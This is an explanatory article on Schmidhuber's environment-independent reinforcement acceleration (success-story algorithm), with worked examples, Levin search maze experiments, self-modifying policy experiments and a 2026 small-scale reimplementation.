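# Environment-independent reinforcement acceleration (EIRA) and Schmidhuber's self-modifying policies

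## A learner with one life and the rule for undoing its changes

Environment-independent reinforcement acceleration (EIRA) is a rule by which a learning program decides which changes to its own behaviour to keep. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues published it in the mid-1990s. The learner saves its old settings whenever it changes something. At intervals, it compares the rate of reward since each change with the rate before it. If a change has not increased the rate, the learner restores the old settings. From 1997, Schmidhuber's group used a slightly different form of the method, called the success-story algorithm (SSA).

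EIRA belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and tries to collect more of them. The modifiable part of such a learner is its policy, which determines its next action. The policy is often a table of probabilities, one for each possible action. In *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997) call anything that modifies the policy a "learning algorithm", and EIRA works the same way whichever algorithm made the change.

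A policy also carries an inductive bias, which is a learner's preference for some solutions over others when it starts a new task. For example, a maze-running program that turns left at most junctions will find routes with mostly left turns sooner than routes with mostly right turns. Changing the policy changes this bias, which may help or hurt on the next task.

Many of the problems that interested Schmidhuber's group were partially observable, meaning that the learner cannot determine its state from the current input. In the mazes of *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019), which reuses the success-story algorithm, the learner senses only whether the four neighbouring cells are free or blocked, so many places look identical. Standard methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, have trouble with these problems. Q-learning's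 convergence proof assumes that the input identifies the state and that the learner can gather unlimited data. EIRA needs neither assumption, which is what "environment-independent" means.

### One life, no resets

Reinforcement learning experiments usually consist of repeated trials, and the experimenter resets everything between them. Schmidhuber's learner has a single life that runs from time 0 to some time T, which it need not know in advance. Its clock is never reset, so if it attempts a task several times, it keeps adding to the same totals of time and reward.

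The time a learner spends analysing past events counts in its average reward, even though it earns no reward from other activity during that time. Early changes to the policy also influence later ones, because they alter what the learner does next and therefore what it finds out and changes afterwards. The only evidence about any change is the reward that has arrived since the learner made it. The learner cannot go back to the same moment and see how life would have gone without the change.

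Under these conditions, even trying every policy can fail. Suppose there are only a thousand possible policies, and the learner runs each for a while and then settles on the one that earned the most reward. Policy seven may earn the most, but 993 other policies run before the learner returns to it. Any of them may shut a door, use up a resource or provoke another learner into changing its behaviour, so that policy seven no longer runs in the world where it did best. It is also unclear how long each trial should last, since reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it. The testing may use up most of the learner's life.

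Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, state the goal in terms of average reward. Let R(t) be all the reward collected up to time t, and let T be the end of the learner's life. At time t, the learner wants its average over the rest of its life, (R(T) − R(t)) / (T − t), to exceed its current average. The current average is undefined until one picks a starting point for it, and when outcomes vary from trial to trial, it is unclear how many trials back the learner should look. EIRA measures from the moments when the learner made the changes that still stand, so it doesn't need a fixed window.

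### The rule step by step

The records sit on a stack, a list where a program adds and removes entries only at the top. A surviving change (the papers call it "valid") is one the rule has not yet undone. A checkpoint is a moment when the rule tests the surviving changes.

1. When a change begins, at time t_i, the learner pushes three things onto the stack: the time t_i, the total reward so far R(t_i), and a copy of every part of the policy that the change is about to alter. Then it makes the change.
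2. At a checkpoint, at time t, the rule works out the reward rate since each surviving change. For the i-th change from the bottom of the stack this is Q(i,t) = (R(t) − R(t_i)) / (t − t_i).
3. If the stack is empty, the checkpoint is over. If one change is left, the checkpoint is over provided that Q(1,t) exceeds the lifetime average R(t)/t. If there are more, it is over provided that the rate since the topmost change exceeds the rate since the change directly beneath it.
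4. Otherwise the rule pops the topmost change: it removes the entry and restores the saved parts of the policy. Then it goes back to step 3.

Nothing new goes onto the stack until the entries already there have passed a checkpoint. A tie counts as a failure. The time spent restoring old settings also counts in the reward rate. Schmidhuber (1994) points out in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* that undoing one change can therefore lower the rate since the change beneath it enough that the earlier change must be undone too, and that this process can in principle empty the whole stack.

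The theorem about EIRA is that at the end of every checkpoint the surviving changes satisfy

R(t)/t < Q(1,t) < Q(2,t) < … < Q(n,t).

This chain of inequalities is the success-story criterion, called the reinforcement acceleration criterion in 1996. It holds when the learner has received reward faster since the first surviving change than over its whole life, faster still since the second, and so on up the stack.

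Suppose a learner makes change A at t = 100, when its total reward is 10, and change B at t = 200, when the total is 30. By t = 300 the total is 60. The learner collects only 5 more by t = 400 and nothing after that.

| Time | Total reward | Rate over whole life | Rate since A | Rate since B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.300 | Both changes stay |
| 400 | 65 | 0.163 | 0.183 | 0.175 | The rule undoes B |
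| 650 | 65 | 0.100 | 0.100 | – | The rule undoes A |

At t = 400 the rate since B has dropped below the rate since A, so the learner restores the policy it had just before t = 200. A stays for now because 0.183 is still higher than 0.163. If no more reward comes, the learner undoes A at t = 650, whether A was a bad change or someone disconnected the source of the reward.

The reward rate since A is a weighted average of the rate between A and B and the rate since B, so the rate since B exceeds the rate since A exactly when it exceeds the rate between them. That interval is over, so its rate is fixed. The reward rate since each change must therefore exceed a fixed threshold, which is the rate from the previous surviving change (or from birth) up to that change. The thresholds, 10/100 = 0.1 for A and 20/100 = 0.2 for B, explain the dates in the table. The learner undoes B because the rate since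 B is 0.175, which is below 0.2. It undoes A when the 55 units of reward since A are spread over 550 time steps, which brings the rate down to 0.1.

The bars also give a short proof of the theorem that checking only the top of the stack is enough to guarantee the whole chain. Suppose the topmost change clears its bar, which is the rate that the change beneath it was showing when the learner pushed the topmost one. The rate since the lower change is now an average of that bar and the higher rate since the topmost change, so it is above that bar. The lower change passed the checkpoint when the learner pushed the topmost one, so the topmost change's bar is higher than the lower change's own. The lower change therefore still clears its own bar. By induction, so does every change down to the bottom of the stack. The induction works because an entry always has the same entries beneath it as when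 the learner pushed it.

The bars therefore rise from the bottom of the stack to the top. Old changes have low bars and long records, which makes them hard to undo. In Schmidhuber's 1994 experiments, the rule rarely went below the ten most recent groups of changes. He suggested that a learner with limited memory could overwrite the oldest entries with new ones.

A change that lowers reward at first can survive if the later gains are large enough and no checkpoint comes too early. For example, a learner might go through three stretches of equal length with reward rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, and make a change at the end of the first. A checkpoint at the end of the third stretch would keep the change, because the reward rate since the change is 0.3 and the lifetime average is 0.267. A checkpoint at the end of the second stretch would undo it, because the rate since the change is 0.1 and the overall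 average is 0.15. A second change between the second and third stretches would trigger this earlier test, since a checkpoint comes before every new entry. The first change would then be undone, even though the rates at the end of the third stretch with both changes in place, 0.267, 0.3 and 0.5, would satisfy the criterion. Later versions let the policy itself influence the timing of checkpoints because a change whose benefits come late needs a late checkpoint.

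### From "useful" programs to success stories

Schmidhuber described the method in his November 1994 Munich report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, without using either of its later names. He wrote about "useful self-modification programs", which are sequences of instructions that alter the learner's own probabilities, and their payoff/time ratios. A fixed "top-level" procedure ran the test after every instruction, except while such a program was still running. Each altered probability distribution had its own stack entry, which pointed to the entry where its program had begun, and the test measured the payoff/time ratio from that point.

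The name EIRA comes from a June 1995 technical note, the write-up of an invited talk in Hong Kong. *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1999) draws on both that note and the 1994 report. *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1996) applies the rule to a program search that favours instructions from earlier successful programs. By 1997 the rule was called the success-story algorithm (SSA). *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) gives EIRA and SSA as two names for one method.

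The 1997 version records times differently. The stack holds tags, each a pair of a time and the total reward up to then. The learner writes a tag at the end of each call of the algorithm, before making its next changes, and saves the old policy components above the tag as changes occur. All changes between two calls therefore share a starting time and are kept or undone together. That starting time is the preceding call, which may be some time before the change itself. The algorithm is also called less often. It runs when an "evaluation criterion" is met, which the user can define in many ways, for instance as the arrival of a certain number of rewards. The inequality is the same in both versions.

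### What the guarantee covers

The theorem holds in any environment, with no conditions on how reward arises, because it describes the learner's own records. After a checkpoint, reward has come in faster since each surviving change than before it. The theorem does not show that the change caused the improvement or that the improvement will continue. Schmidhuber and his co-authors acknowledge this, writing that between one call and the next the learner simply assumes that changes which have survived so far will remain useful.

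An empty stack also satisfies the criterion. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, a later restatement of the method, calls this the "trivial case". A learner that never changes anything, or that undoes every change it tries, therefore meets the criterion throughout its life.

Schmidhuber and colleagues give two conditions for getting beyond the trivial case. The environment and the learner's available actions must allow changes that speed up reward over the long term, and no instruction's probability may fall to zero, so that the learner keeps trying things. It will then occasionally make changes and keep those that pass, and "in this sense, it cannot help getting better". This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it sets no time limit and the learner's life is finite. They also concede that nothing general can be said about the speed of improvement. The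 method is not guaranteed to find the best policy or to raise reward in every interval of a given length.

A change may pass its test by luck, because extra reward happened to follow it. Schmidhuber discussed this problem in 1994, under the heading of changes that are "useful just by chance". He accepts that the learner can never prove that a particular change caused an increase in reward. An observer with complete knowledge of the environment might see at once that a surviving change is harmful, but the learner can only work from past experience, as all inductive inference must. Schmidhuber adds that a lucky change is not catastrophic. If a harmful change stays on the stack for long, it is typically because later, truly useful changes have more than made up for it, and the learner can always cancel its effect by making another change.

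These replies partly succeed. A harmful change that survived because of a windfall does not usually last if nothing is above it on the stack, because the windfall is averaged over more and more time and the reward rate falls towards the rate the change must beat. But once a good change sits on top, the harmful one gets credit for the good one's gains, and the rule cannot remove it without first removing the good one, since it can remove entries only from the top. This is hard to fix because the same accounting lets an early change earn credit for setting up later ones, which was the purpose of the design, and the reward record looks the same whether the early change set up the later ones or merely came first.

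Changes that have no effect can also survive. Suppose reward arrives at random at an average rate of 0.2 per step whatever the learner does, but the first 100 steps bring only 10 units. A useless change made at t = 100 then only has to be followed by an average reward above 0.1 per step, so it has a good chance of lasting for the learner's whole life. Schmidhuber and colleagues rightly say that the criterion cannot justify permanent changes in random environments, but an unjustified change can still survive. Longer gaps between checkpoints help, because the reward rates being compared then rest on more data. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, says that the learner itself learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable.

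Trends in the environment can make the rule undo good changes or keep bad ones. If reward keeps falling no matter what the learner does, every change eventually fails the test, leaving only the trivial case in which no changes remain. The 1997 paper lists this as a limitation. If reward keeps rising on its own, every change passes. When the task changes partway through life, the learner cannot tell this from a delayed effect of its own actions. It undoes changes in reverse order until the remaining policy suits both the old task and the new one, which may mean returning to the initial policy if the tasks have nothing in common. Schmidhuber defends this as sensible for a learner with no other information. He also notes that the rule restores only the policy, so a door that the learner broke while following a bad policy stays broken.

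In some environments, which Schmidhuber calls "cruel", past experience is useless for planning. He argues that almost all conceivable environments are cruel, because almost all sequences of problems lack any regularity that could carry over from one problem to the next. No learning method works there, and he does not count this against his own. EIRA is meant for environments with regularities, where it measures whether a change is good instead of proving it. *Goedel Machines* (2003), which proposes requiring a proof, criticizes SSA because it does not necessarily encourage provably optimal changes.

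Experiments are needed to show how much reward the rule gains in practice. In 1996, Schmidhuber illustrated the method with an early system that treated every connection of a recurrent neural network (one whose outputs feed back into it) as a separate learner under EIRA. Each connection's environment kept changing because the other connections were learning too.

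## Levin search combined with EIRA on mazes

EIRA decides which policy changes to keep, but another method has to propose them. *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1996), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 1996, uses Levin search for this. The learner searches for a program that solves a maze and then makes the instructions in that program more probable. Wiering and Schmidhuber found that raising the probabilities greatly shortened later searches and that filtering these changes with EIRA shortened them further. Schmidhuber and colleagues described experiments of this kind in detail in their 1997 article on shifting inductive bias, which uses the success-story algorithm as the filter.

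### How Levin search divides its time

Levin search looks for a program that solves a problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody needs to know in advance which program will work or how long it must run. Because some programs never stop, the search gives each one a time limit proportional to the program's probability and raises the limits in phases. The computer scientist Leonid Levin published the method in 1973. Levin recalls noticing that constructions like those in Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of informational complexity give, for any search problem, an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor.

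The version that Schmidhuber and colleagues programmed works as follows.

1. Set the phase number N to 1.
2. Take every program whose probability D is at least 1/N, and run it for at most D × N / c steps, where c is a constant chosen beforehand.
3. If a program solves the problem, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise double N and go back to step 2. If N has reached a preset maximum, give up and return an empty program.

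With c = 0.005, for example, a program of probability 1/1000 first qualifies in phase 1024, where it may run for about 205 steps. If that is too short, it gets about 410 steps in the next phase. A program that is half as probable has to wait one phase longer, and so does a program that needs twice as much time. The search therefore tests possible solutions roughly in order of their Levin complexity,

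Kt(s) = min over q of { −log D(q) + log t(q, s) },

where q is any program that produces the solution s and t(q, s) is the number of steps it takes.

Levin search is optimal up to a constant factor. Suppose c = 1 and some program of probability D solves the problem in t steps. The program succeeds by the first phase in which D × N is at least t. Because N doubles each phase, N is less than 2t/D in that phase. In the theoretical version the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, so a phase takes at most N steps, and all the earlier phases together take fewer than N. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4t/D steps. The factor 4/D depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. If some program solves the problem in time that grows with the square of the problem size, the running time of Levin search grows no faster than that.

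The constant can still be enormous. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber put it at 2 to the power of the program's length in bits. If the shortest fast program is 50 bits long, the search takes about 10^15 times as long as running that program, so a solution that takes one second to compute would take more than thirty million years to find. They say this factor has limited the method's practical use. To reduce it, they give short codes to a few powerful instructions suited to the problem, which makes useful programs more probable but also limits or biases what the search can find.

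### A large maze with a simple route

Schmidhuber and colleagues first ran Levin search without learning on a maze of 39 × 38 cells. The maze has 952 free cells, and the shortest path from its single start to its single goal takes 127 steps. An earlier partially observable maze by McCallum had 23 free cells.

The programs are built from a set of nine instructions. Eight of them make the agent step forward until a certain condition holds and then turn left, turn right or keep its direction. The condition is that the way ahead is blocked, the cell on the left is free, or the cell on the right is free. The agent can sense only these three things, so the maze is partially observable. The ninth instruction, Jump, sends the program back to a given line a given number of times. If the agent hits a wall, the program ends and the next one begins from the start position.

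After 97,395,311 steps, Levin search found a program that follows the shortest path:

1. Step forward until the cell on the left is free.
2. Jump to line 1, three times.
3. Step forward until the cell on the left is free, then turn left.
4. Jump to line 1, five times.

Lines 1 and 2 take the agent past four openings on its left, and line 3 turns it into the fifth. Line 4 makes it do this six times. The agent cannot see how many openings it has passed, but the program's position in its loops tracks this number.

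All nine instructions start out equally probable. Each Jump also needs one of four target lines and one of six repetition counts. The probability of the program is (1/9)^4 × (1/4)^2 × (1/6)^2, which is 1/3,779,136 or about 2.65 × 10^-7. The program does not qualify in phase 2^21 (2,097,152) but does in phase 2^22 (4,194,304), where it may run for about 222 steps. That is enough for the 127-step path plus the turns and jumps, so the program succeeds the first time the search runs it.

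The same route written without loops takes 30 instructions and has a probability of about 2 × 10^-29, far too low for the search to find it in practice. With Jump, the program is about 22 bits. The search is feasible because the route repeats itself and because the designers supplied instructions that move the agent from one opening to the next. Schmidhuber and colleagues report similar results on many other mazes with solutions of this kind. A maze with an irregular route would need a long program, and Levin search would have no advantage there.

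They also tried random search and three versions of Q-learning on the maze, all without Jump. The first Q-learner received its exact position, which made the maze fully observable. It solved the maze in 694,933 steps on average over ten runs, while Levin search needed about 140 times as many for the harder problem. The second Q-learner received only the state of the four neighbouring cells, and the third only its five most recent instructions. Neither reached the goal within a billion steps in any of five runs, and random search failed too.

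Wiering and Schmidhuber write that Levin search can easily outperform Q-learning on such mazes, but this is true only of the Q-learners with restricted inputs. The one that sensed its neighbouring cells had no memory, so it could not count openings. The one that received its past instructions could not sense walls, but the comparison with it is fairer than it looks, because its table could represent the winning route. After four walks without a turn, it should choose the walk that ends in a left turn, and otherwise it should walk on without turning. It never found this policy, probably because it had to make about 30 suitable moves before receiving its first positive reward, whereas Levin search had to find only four instructions and the settings of two loops.

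### Learning from earlier solutions

Plain Levin search starts afresh on every problem. Adaptive Levin search instead raises the probability of instructions that appeared in earlier successful programs. The learner keeps a separate set of probabilities for each line of a program, and this table is its policy. When the search finds a solution, the learner updates the probabilities for each line of the successful program. If P is the probability of an instruction on that line and γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

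- the instruction that the program used goes from P to P + γ(1 − P);
- every other instruction goes from P to (1 − γ)P.

The probabilities on each line still add up to 1. With nine equally probable instructions and γ = 0.2, the probability of the successful instruction rises from 0.111 to 0.289, and that of each other instruction falls to 0.089. A program of four simple instructions becomes about 46 times as probable after one success. The learner updates the probabilities of Jump's target lines and repetition counts in the same way.

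An update may not help with the next problem. It makes a program that differs from the last solution on every line less probable, so the search takes longer to reach it. To filter out unhelpful updates, the learner treats each one as a policy change, with a checkpoint after each Levin search and before the next update. Time is the number of forward steps and turns in all the programs tested, so a long search lowers the reward rate measured since each surviving change and may cause the learner to undo some of them.

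### Seven goals in one maze

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the combination on a 23 × 23 maze with seven goals at increasing distances from the start. Each simulation had 40 epochs. In each of the first ten, the learner had to find goals 1 to 4 in order. Each later block of ten epochs added one more goal, up to goal 7. Each time the learner found a goal, it received a reward of 1 divided by the path length and updated its probabilities.

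They ran the sequence in two ways. In one, they reset all probabilities to equal values whenever the set of goals changed, so the learner could carry over experience only within a set. In the other, the learner kept its probabilities throughout. The table shows how many thousand steps each method needed in the first epoch of each goal set and in the whole simulation.

| Method | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 | All 40 epochs |
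|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 | – |
| Adaptive, resets | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 | 1,670 |
| Adaptive with filter, resets | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 | 1,050 |
| Adaptive, no resets | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 | 1,820 |
| Adaptive with filter, no resets | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 | 873 |

Most of the gain comes from the adaptive search. On the set of seven goals with resets, it cut the number of steps from 27.8 million to 650,000, a factor of 43. Adding the filter cut it to 405,000, another factor of 1.6. The order of the tasks also matters. Plain Levin search needed 17.3 million steps for goal 7 alone, over forty times what the filtered learner needed to find all seven goals in order. Schmidhuber and colleagues chose a sequence in which solutions to the easy goals contain parts of the solutions to the harder ones, the kind of regularity their method depends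 on.

With resets, the unfiltered learner took 6% to 67% more steps than the filtered one in these first epochs; without resets, it took 13% to 126% more. Schmidhuber and colleagues give the last figure as 26%, but their step counts for goals 1 to 6 (192,000 against 85,000) imply 126%.

Over the whole simulation, the filter saved 620,000 steps with resets and 947,000 without. About two thirds of the savings without resets came after the first epochs, when the learner searched again for goals it had already found. The unfiltered learner spent 840,000 steps on those later epochs and the filtered one about 200,000. This suggests that the filter helped mainly by preventing updates for one goal from disrupting the search for another.

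#### Overfitting to goal 5

The largest first-epoch gain came when goal 6 joined the set. The simplest program for goal 5 has four lines:

1. Step forward until blocked, then turn left.
2. Jump to line 1, eleven times.
3. Step forward until blocked, then turn right.
4. Step forward until blocked, then turn right.

The simplest program for goal 6 differs from the goal 5 program only in line 4, which becomes "Jump to line 3, three times". The probabilities of a Jump on line 4, of its target and of its repetition count all have to change. But each success with the goal 5 program makes a Jump on line 4 less probable. At γ = 0.2, ten such updates in a row would lower its probability from 0.111 to 0.012. The same updates make the three shared lines more probable, so the missing Jump on line 4 becomes the main obstacle.

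Another solution to goal 5 has "Jump to line 3, once" on line 4. It is slightly more complex, but a learner that has acquired it can reach goal 6 by changing only the repetition count. Nothing in the unfiltered learner favors this solution, because its updates reward whatever worked on the current goal.

With the filter, the long, fruitless search for goal 6 lowers the reward rate measured since the recent updates. The learner undoes these updates until the success-story criterion holds again, which makes Jump more probable and speeds up the search for goal 6. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that the learner undid the updates before it found goal 6. Because checkpoints come only between searches, at least one search must first have reached its maximum phase and failed.

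The filter undid most of the learned changes to the probability distributions. At the end of the simulation with resets, 61 changes remained, compared with 377 without the filter. In the simulation without resets, 63 remained, compared with 996. Solving one goal changes several distributions at once, so the number of solved goals is smaller than these figures.

#### When old experience gets in the way

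Even with the filter, carrying experience over did not always help. When goal 5 first appeared, the filtered learner needed 345,000 steps if it had kept its probabilities and 237,000 if it had reset them at the start of the set. Ten epochs on goals 1 to 4 had tuned the probabilities too closely to those goals. In the last two sets the old experience was useful and made the learner that kept its probabilities much faster at first.

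However, the filtered learner did not end up faster. In the last epoch of the simulation, it needed 4,728 steps to find all seven goals without resets and 2,673 with them. Schmidhuber and colleagues blame "evolutionary ballast", meaning leftovers from earlier solutions that help the learner find an acceptable program quickly but not the best one. In the last epochs of the first three sets, the filter made no difference to the learner with resets.

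#### How fair was the comparison?

Schmidhuber and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method by trying all 95 values from 0.01 to 0.95 and keeping the one with the fewest total steps. With resets, the best rate was 0.32 for the unfiltered learner and 0.45 for the filtered one. Without resets, the best rates were 0.05 and 0.2. They also gave the filtered learner random noise of up to ±0.05, which helped it slightly, but left noise out for the unfiltered learner because it made the results worse. The comparison therefore uses each method's best settings, but part of the measured advantage may come from the noise and from choosing the best of many runs.

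This tuning also conflicts with the idea of a learner with a single life, which cannot be repeated 95 times to find the right learning rate. The totals leave out the steps spent on tuning. If the rate has to be set in advance, the filter looks more valuable than its speed-ups at the best rates suggest, because it makes the learner less sensitive to the rate. The filtered learner solved every task within 100 million steps at every learning rate. Without the filter or resets, the learner worked only at small rates and failed on many goals across large parts of the range.

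The results provide little evidence about Levin search in its general form, because the nine instructions do not make up a universal programming language. They cannot even express a complete about-turn in a corridor. Schaul and Schmidhuber call the 1996 method a "non-universal variant". The optimality result still applies in a weaker form, in that the search is within a constant factor of the best program that can be written with these instructions. The adaptive updates have no such guarantee, and Schmidhuber and colleagues describe them as a heuristic.

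### A small reimplementation

In May 2026 the Sutro Group, a research collective, published cybertronai's *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026), a catalogue of 58 small re-creations of experiments from Schmidhuber's papers. Teams of AI agents built it between 6 and 8 May, according to cybertronai's *Session Report* (2026). One re-creation tests the filter on a 5 × 5 maze with 21 free cells, and the catalogue lists it as a successful reproduction of the 1997 article.

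Unlike the original, the test in cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes* has no program search. The policy is a table of 192 numbers, and the changes come from REINFORCE, a gradient method that makes actions more probable when more reward follows them. The agent senses the four neighbouring cells and has one bit of memory. It always starts in the centre, and the goal moves from one corner to the next after every 200 attempts. The experiment therefore tests whether the filter works with another source of changes, and cannot confirm the results for adaptive Levin search.

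The strict rule failed at first because the agent's reward rate dropped whenever the goal moved, and the rule then undid one change after another until the stack was empty. The programmers fixed this by exempting each change from testing for its first 200 steps. cybertronai considers this equivalent to the much longer runs of 1997. The timing of checkpoints may matter more. In the 1997 mazes, a checkpoint came at the end of a search, usually just after the learner had found a goal and received a reward, whereas in the small maze one comes after every five attempts, successful or not.

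Over ten runs with different random seeds, the filter raised the mean solve rate from 0.70 to 0.83. The solve rate is the share of attempts, among the last fifth on each task, in which the agent reached the goal within 60 steps. The gains came on the second task (from 0.65 to 1.00) and the fourth (from 0.63 to 0.90). The rate fell slightly on the third task, from 0.50 to 0.43.

A learner that restarted from a random policy on every task scored 1.00 throughout. The programmers reset it exactly when the task changed, which gave it an advantage over the filter, which receives no such signal. The tasks were also easy to learn from scratch, and because the goals lay in four different directions, a habit learned on one task was mostly a hindrance on the next. In this maze the filter reduced the harm from old habits, but keeping the old policy was still worse than discarding it.

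## Policies that change how they change themselves

In the large-maze experiments, the programmers fixed in advance how a success would change the probabilities. Incremental self-improvement leaves this to the learner. One of its instructions changes the policy, and the learner draws that instruction at random, like any other. The success-story algorithm then determines which changes stay. Such a policy is self-modifying because its own actions can change it, including how it makes later changes. Schmidhuber introduced the design in 1994, and he and colleagues built a simpler version in 1997.

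### Instructions that change the policy

The 1997 learner stores inputs and results in work cells and its program in a row of numbered program cells. In the main experiment, each program cell has a probability distribution over the numbers 0 to 6, which starts out uniform. Together, these distributions make up the policy.

An instruction pointer marks the current program cell. The learner draws a number for that cell and reads it as an instruction. It then draws numbers for the next three cells, which serve as arguments, and executes the instruction. The pointer moves forward four cells. The learner draws again whenever the pointer returns to a cell, so the program becomes stable only once some probabilities are close to 1.

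| Number | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add(a, b, c) | Writes the sum of work cells a and b into work cell c |
| 1 | Sub(a, b, c) | Writes a minus b into c |
| 2 | Mul(a, b, c) | Writes a times b into c |
| 3 | Mov(a, b) | Copies a into b |
| 4 | JumpHome | Sends the pointer back to program cell 0 |
| 5 | IncProb(a, b, c) | Makes number c more probable in program cell 7a + b |
| 6 | EndSelfMod(a) | Ends a run of changes and sets the wait before the next checkpoint |

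IncProb raises a probability by 15% and then rescales the cell's distribution to sum to 1. No probability may fall below 0.001. IncProb is the only way to change the policy, except when old settings are restored at checkpoints. After EndSelfMod, IncProb has no effect until a given number of non-zero rewards have arrived. Then the success-story algorithm tests the surviving changes, and IncProb works again.

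A short sequence shows how one change can lead to others.

1. The pointer is at program cell 8, and the learner draws 5, 1, 5, 5. This is IncProb(1, 5, 5), which makes the number 5 more probable in program cell 12. Its probability rises from 0.143 to 0.161.
2. The pointer moves to cell 12, where the number 5 means IncProb, so another change is now more likely than before. Suppose that the learner draws 5, 1, 6, 2. This makes the number 2 more probable in cell 13, which holds the first argument of the instruction in cell 12. Future IncProbs in cell 12 will therefore more often target cells 14 to 20.
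3. The pointer moves to cell 16, and the learner draws 6 and then 4, which is EndSelfMod(4). It can make no more changes until it has received four more rewards and the checkpoint is over.

The first change affects how often the learner changes itself, and the second affects which cells it changes. If the learner had drawn 5, 1, 5, 2 in the first step, it would have learned about the task in the ordinary way, by making multiplication more probable in cell 12. That draw differs from the actual one only in the last number, so learning and learning to learn use the same instructions.

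### What the policy can and cannot change

The 1994 version gives the policy more control. Its instructions can raise or lower probabilities by an amount the policy chooses, from 1% to 99%. Another instruction copies a probability into a work cell, so the learner can use its own policy as data.

In both versions, the policy can delay its own evaluation, which gives late rewards time to arrive. Schmidhuber also allows the delay because two changes may help together even though each does harm alone. The waiting time counts in the reward rate, so a delay can lower that rate.

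The learner cannot avoid evaluation by never choosing EndSelfMod. In the 1997 version, this instruction has a probability of at least 0.001 at every step, so it comes up within 1,000 instructions on average. However, the wait after EndSelfMod depends on rewards, so a change that makes rewards rarer delays its own test. The learner cannot repair the damage in the meantime because IncProb is switched off. The 1994 learner avoids this problem because its tests do not depend on when rewards arrive.

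Schmidhuber describes the rule that undoes changes as an "unmodifiable" top level. The learner cannot alter the comparison of reward rates, the minimum probability or what counts as a reward. The later Gödel machine, by contrast, is allowed to rewrite even its own test for accepting changes.

### The first experiments

In the first of the 1994 tasks, the learner had to fill 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29, with their own numbers. Every 1,000 time steps, it received one unit of reward for each correct variable, and all variables were then reset to 0. Variable 0 was therefore correct unless the learner changed it. Only one of the learner's 19 instructions could write to the variables, and it was not told which one.

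The second task was a maze of 9 × 6 cells with seven obstacles. The shortest route took 14 moves. The learner could sense whether the neighbouring cells were blocked, but not its own position. It received a reward at the goal and then returned to the start.

Schmidhuber ran each task for a billion time steps, once with working self-modification instructions and once with these instructions disabled.

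| Result | Self-modification off | Self-modification on |
|---|---|---|
| 30 variables: total reward (optimum 30 million) | 1.41 million | 18.7 million |
| 30 variables: reward per round at the end | 1.41 | 23.7 |
| Maze: average steps per trial | 12,637 | 79.7 at the end |
| Maze: steps in the shortest trial | 168 | 22 |

About 1 million of the 1.41 million units came from variable 0, so the learner without self-modification achieved almost nothing. The self-modifying learner improved in bursts. In the maze, its shortest trial was 83 steps after 2.75 million time steps, and it did not improve on that for another 5.28 million. It then broke its record six times within about 2.5 million time steps, reaching 32 steps. When Schmidhuber made the maze inputs unreliable, the learner took far longer but eventually completed a trial in 18 steps.

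These results come from single lives, and Schmidhuber offers them as illustrations, not as a statistical evaluation. He adds that a task may take minutes with one set of instructions and a day with another. The differences in the table are too large to plausibly be luck, but they show only that the learner with self-modification learned something and the one without it did not.

### Five functions of rising difficulty

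The main experiment of 1997 tested whether earlier learning helped with later tasks. The learner received random numbers x, y and z in work cells 0, 1 and 2. It had to write the value of a function into work cell 6, correct to within 0.0001, to receive a reward of 1. There were five functions:

- x + y
- x + y − z
- (x + y − z)²
- (x + y − z)⁴
- (x + y − z)⁸

The programmers introduced each function gradually. The next function's share of the trials rose by one percentage point whenever the learner's reward had accelerated enough over the last two trials. The checkpoint always came after the fifth reward following a run of changes, so the learner could not choose how long to wait in this experiment.

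After about 100 million trials, the learner computed the last function almost perfectly. Its most probable program was:

1. Subtract y from z and write the result into cell 6.
2. Subtract cell 6 from x, which gives x + y − z.
3. Square cell 6.
4. Square cell 6.
5. Square cell 6.
6. Jump back to the first program cell.

Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10^17 trials to solve the last function, a billion times as many. That is close to the number of possible combinations for the program's first five instructions, which fill 20 cells with seven possible numbers each (7^20, or about 8 × 10^16).

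Much of this speed-up comes from the order of the tasks. Once the learner can compute (x + y − z)², it needs only one more squaring instruction for the next function. With equal probabilities in the four relevant cells, it would draw that instruction about once in 2,401 attempts. Random search for the whole program can't build on that earlier solution. A fairer comparison would give a simpler learner the same sequence of functions and let it keep the solutions it found.

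The learner also had to give up its solution to the first function. Its final program starts with z − y and never produces x + y. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that the stack grew and shrank as the tasks changed, because the algorithm removed modifications that were too specific to earlier functions. About 200 of the roughly 500,000 modifications made during the learner's life survived.

### Several learners in one environment

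Schmidhuber and colleagues also describe a task for two agents in a 600 × 500 pixel area with obstacles. Agent A must find a key and open a door for agent B. Agent B must then go through that door, find a second key and open a second door, which clears the way to the goal. Each agent sees at most 50 pixels ahead. Neither agent receives a reward until one of them touches the goal, which earns that agent 5 units and the other 3.

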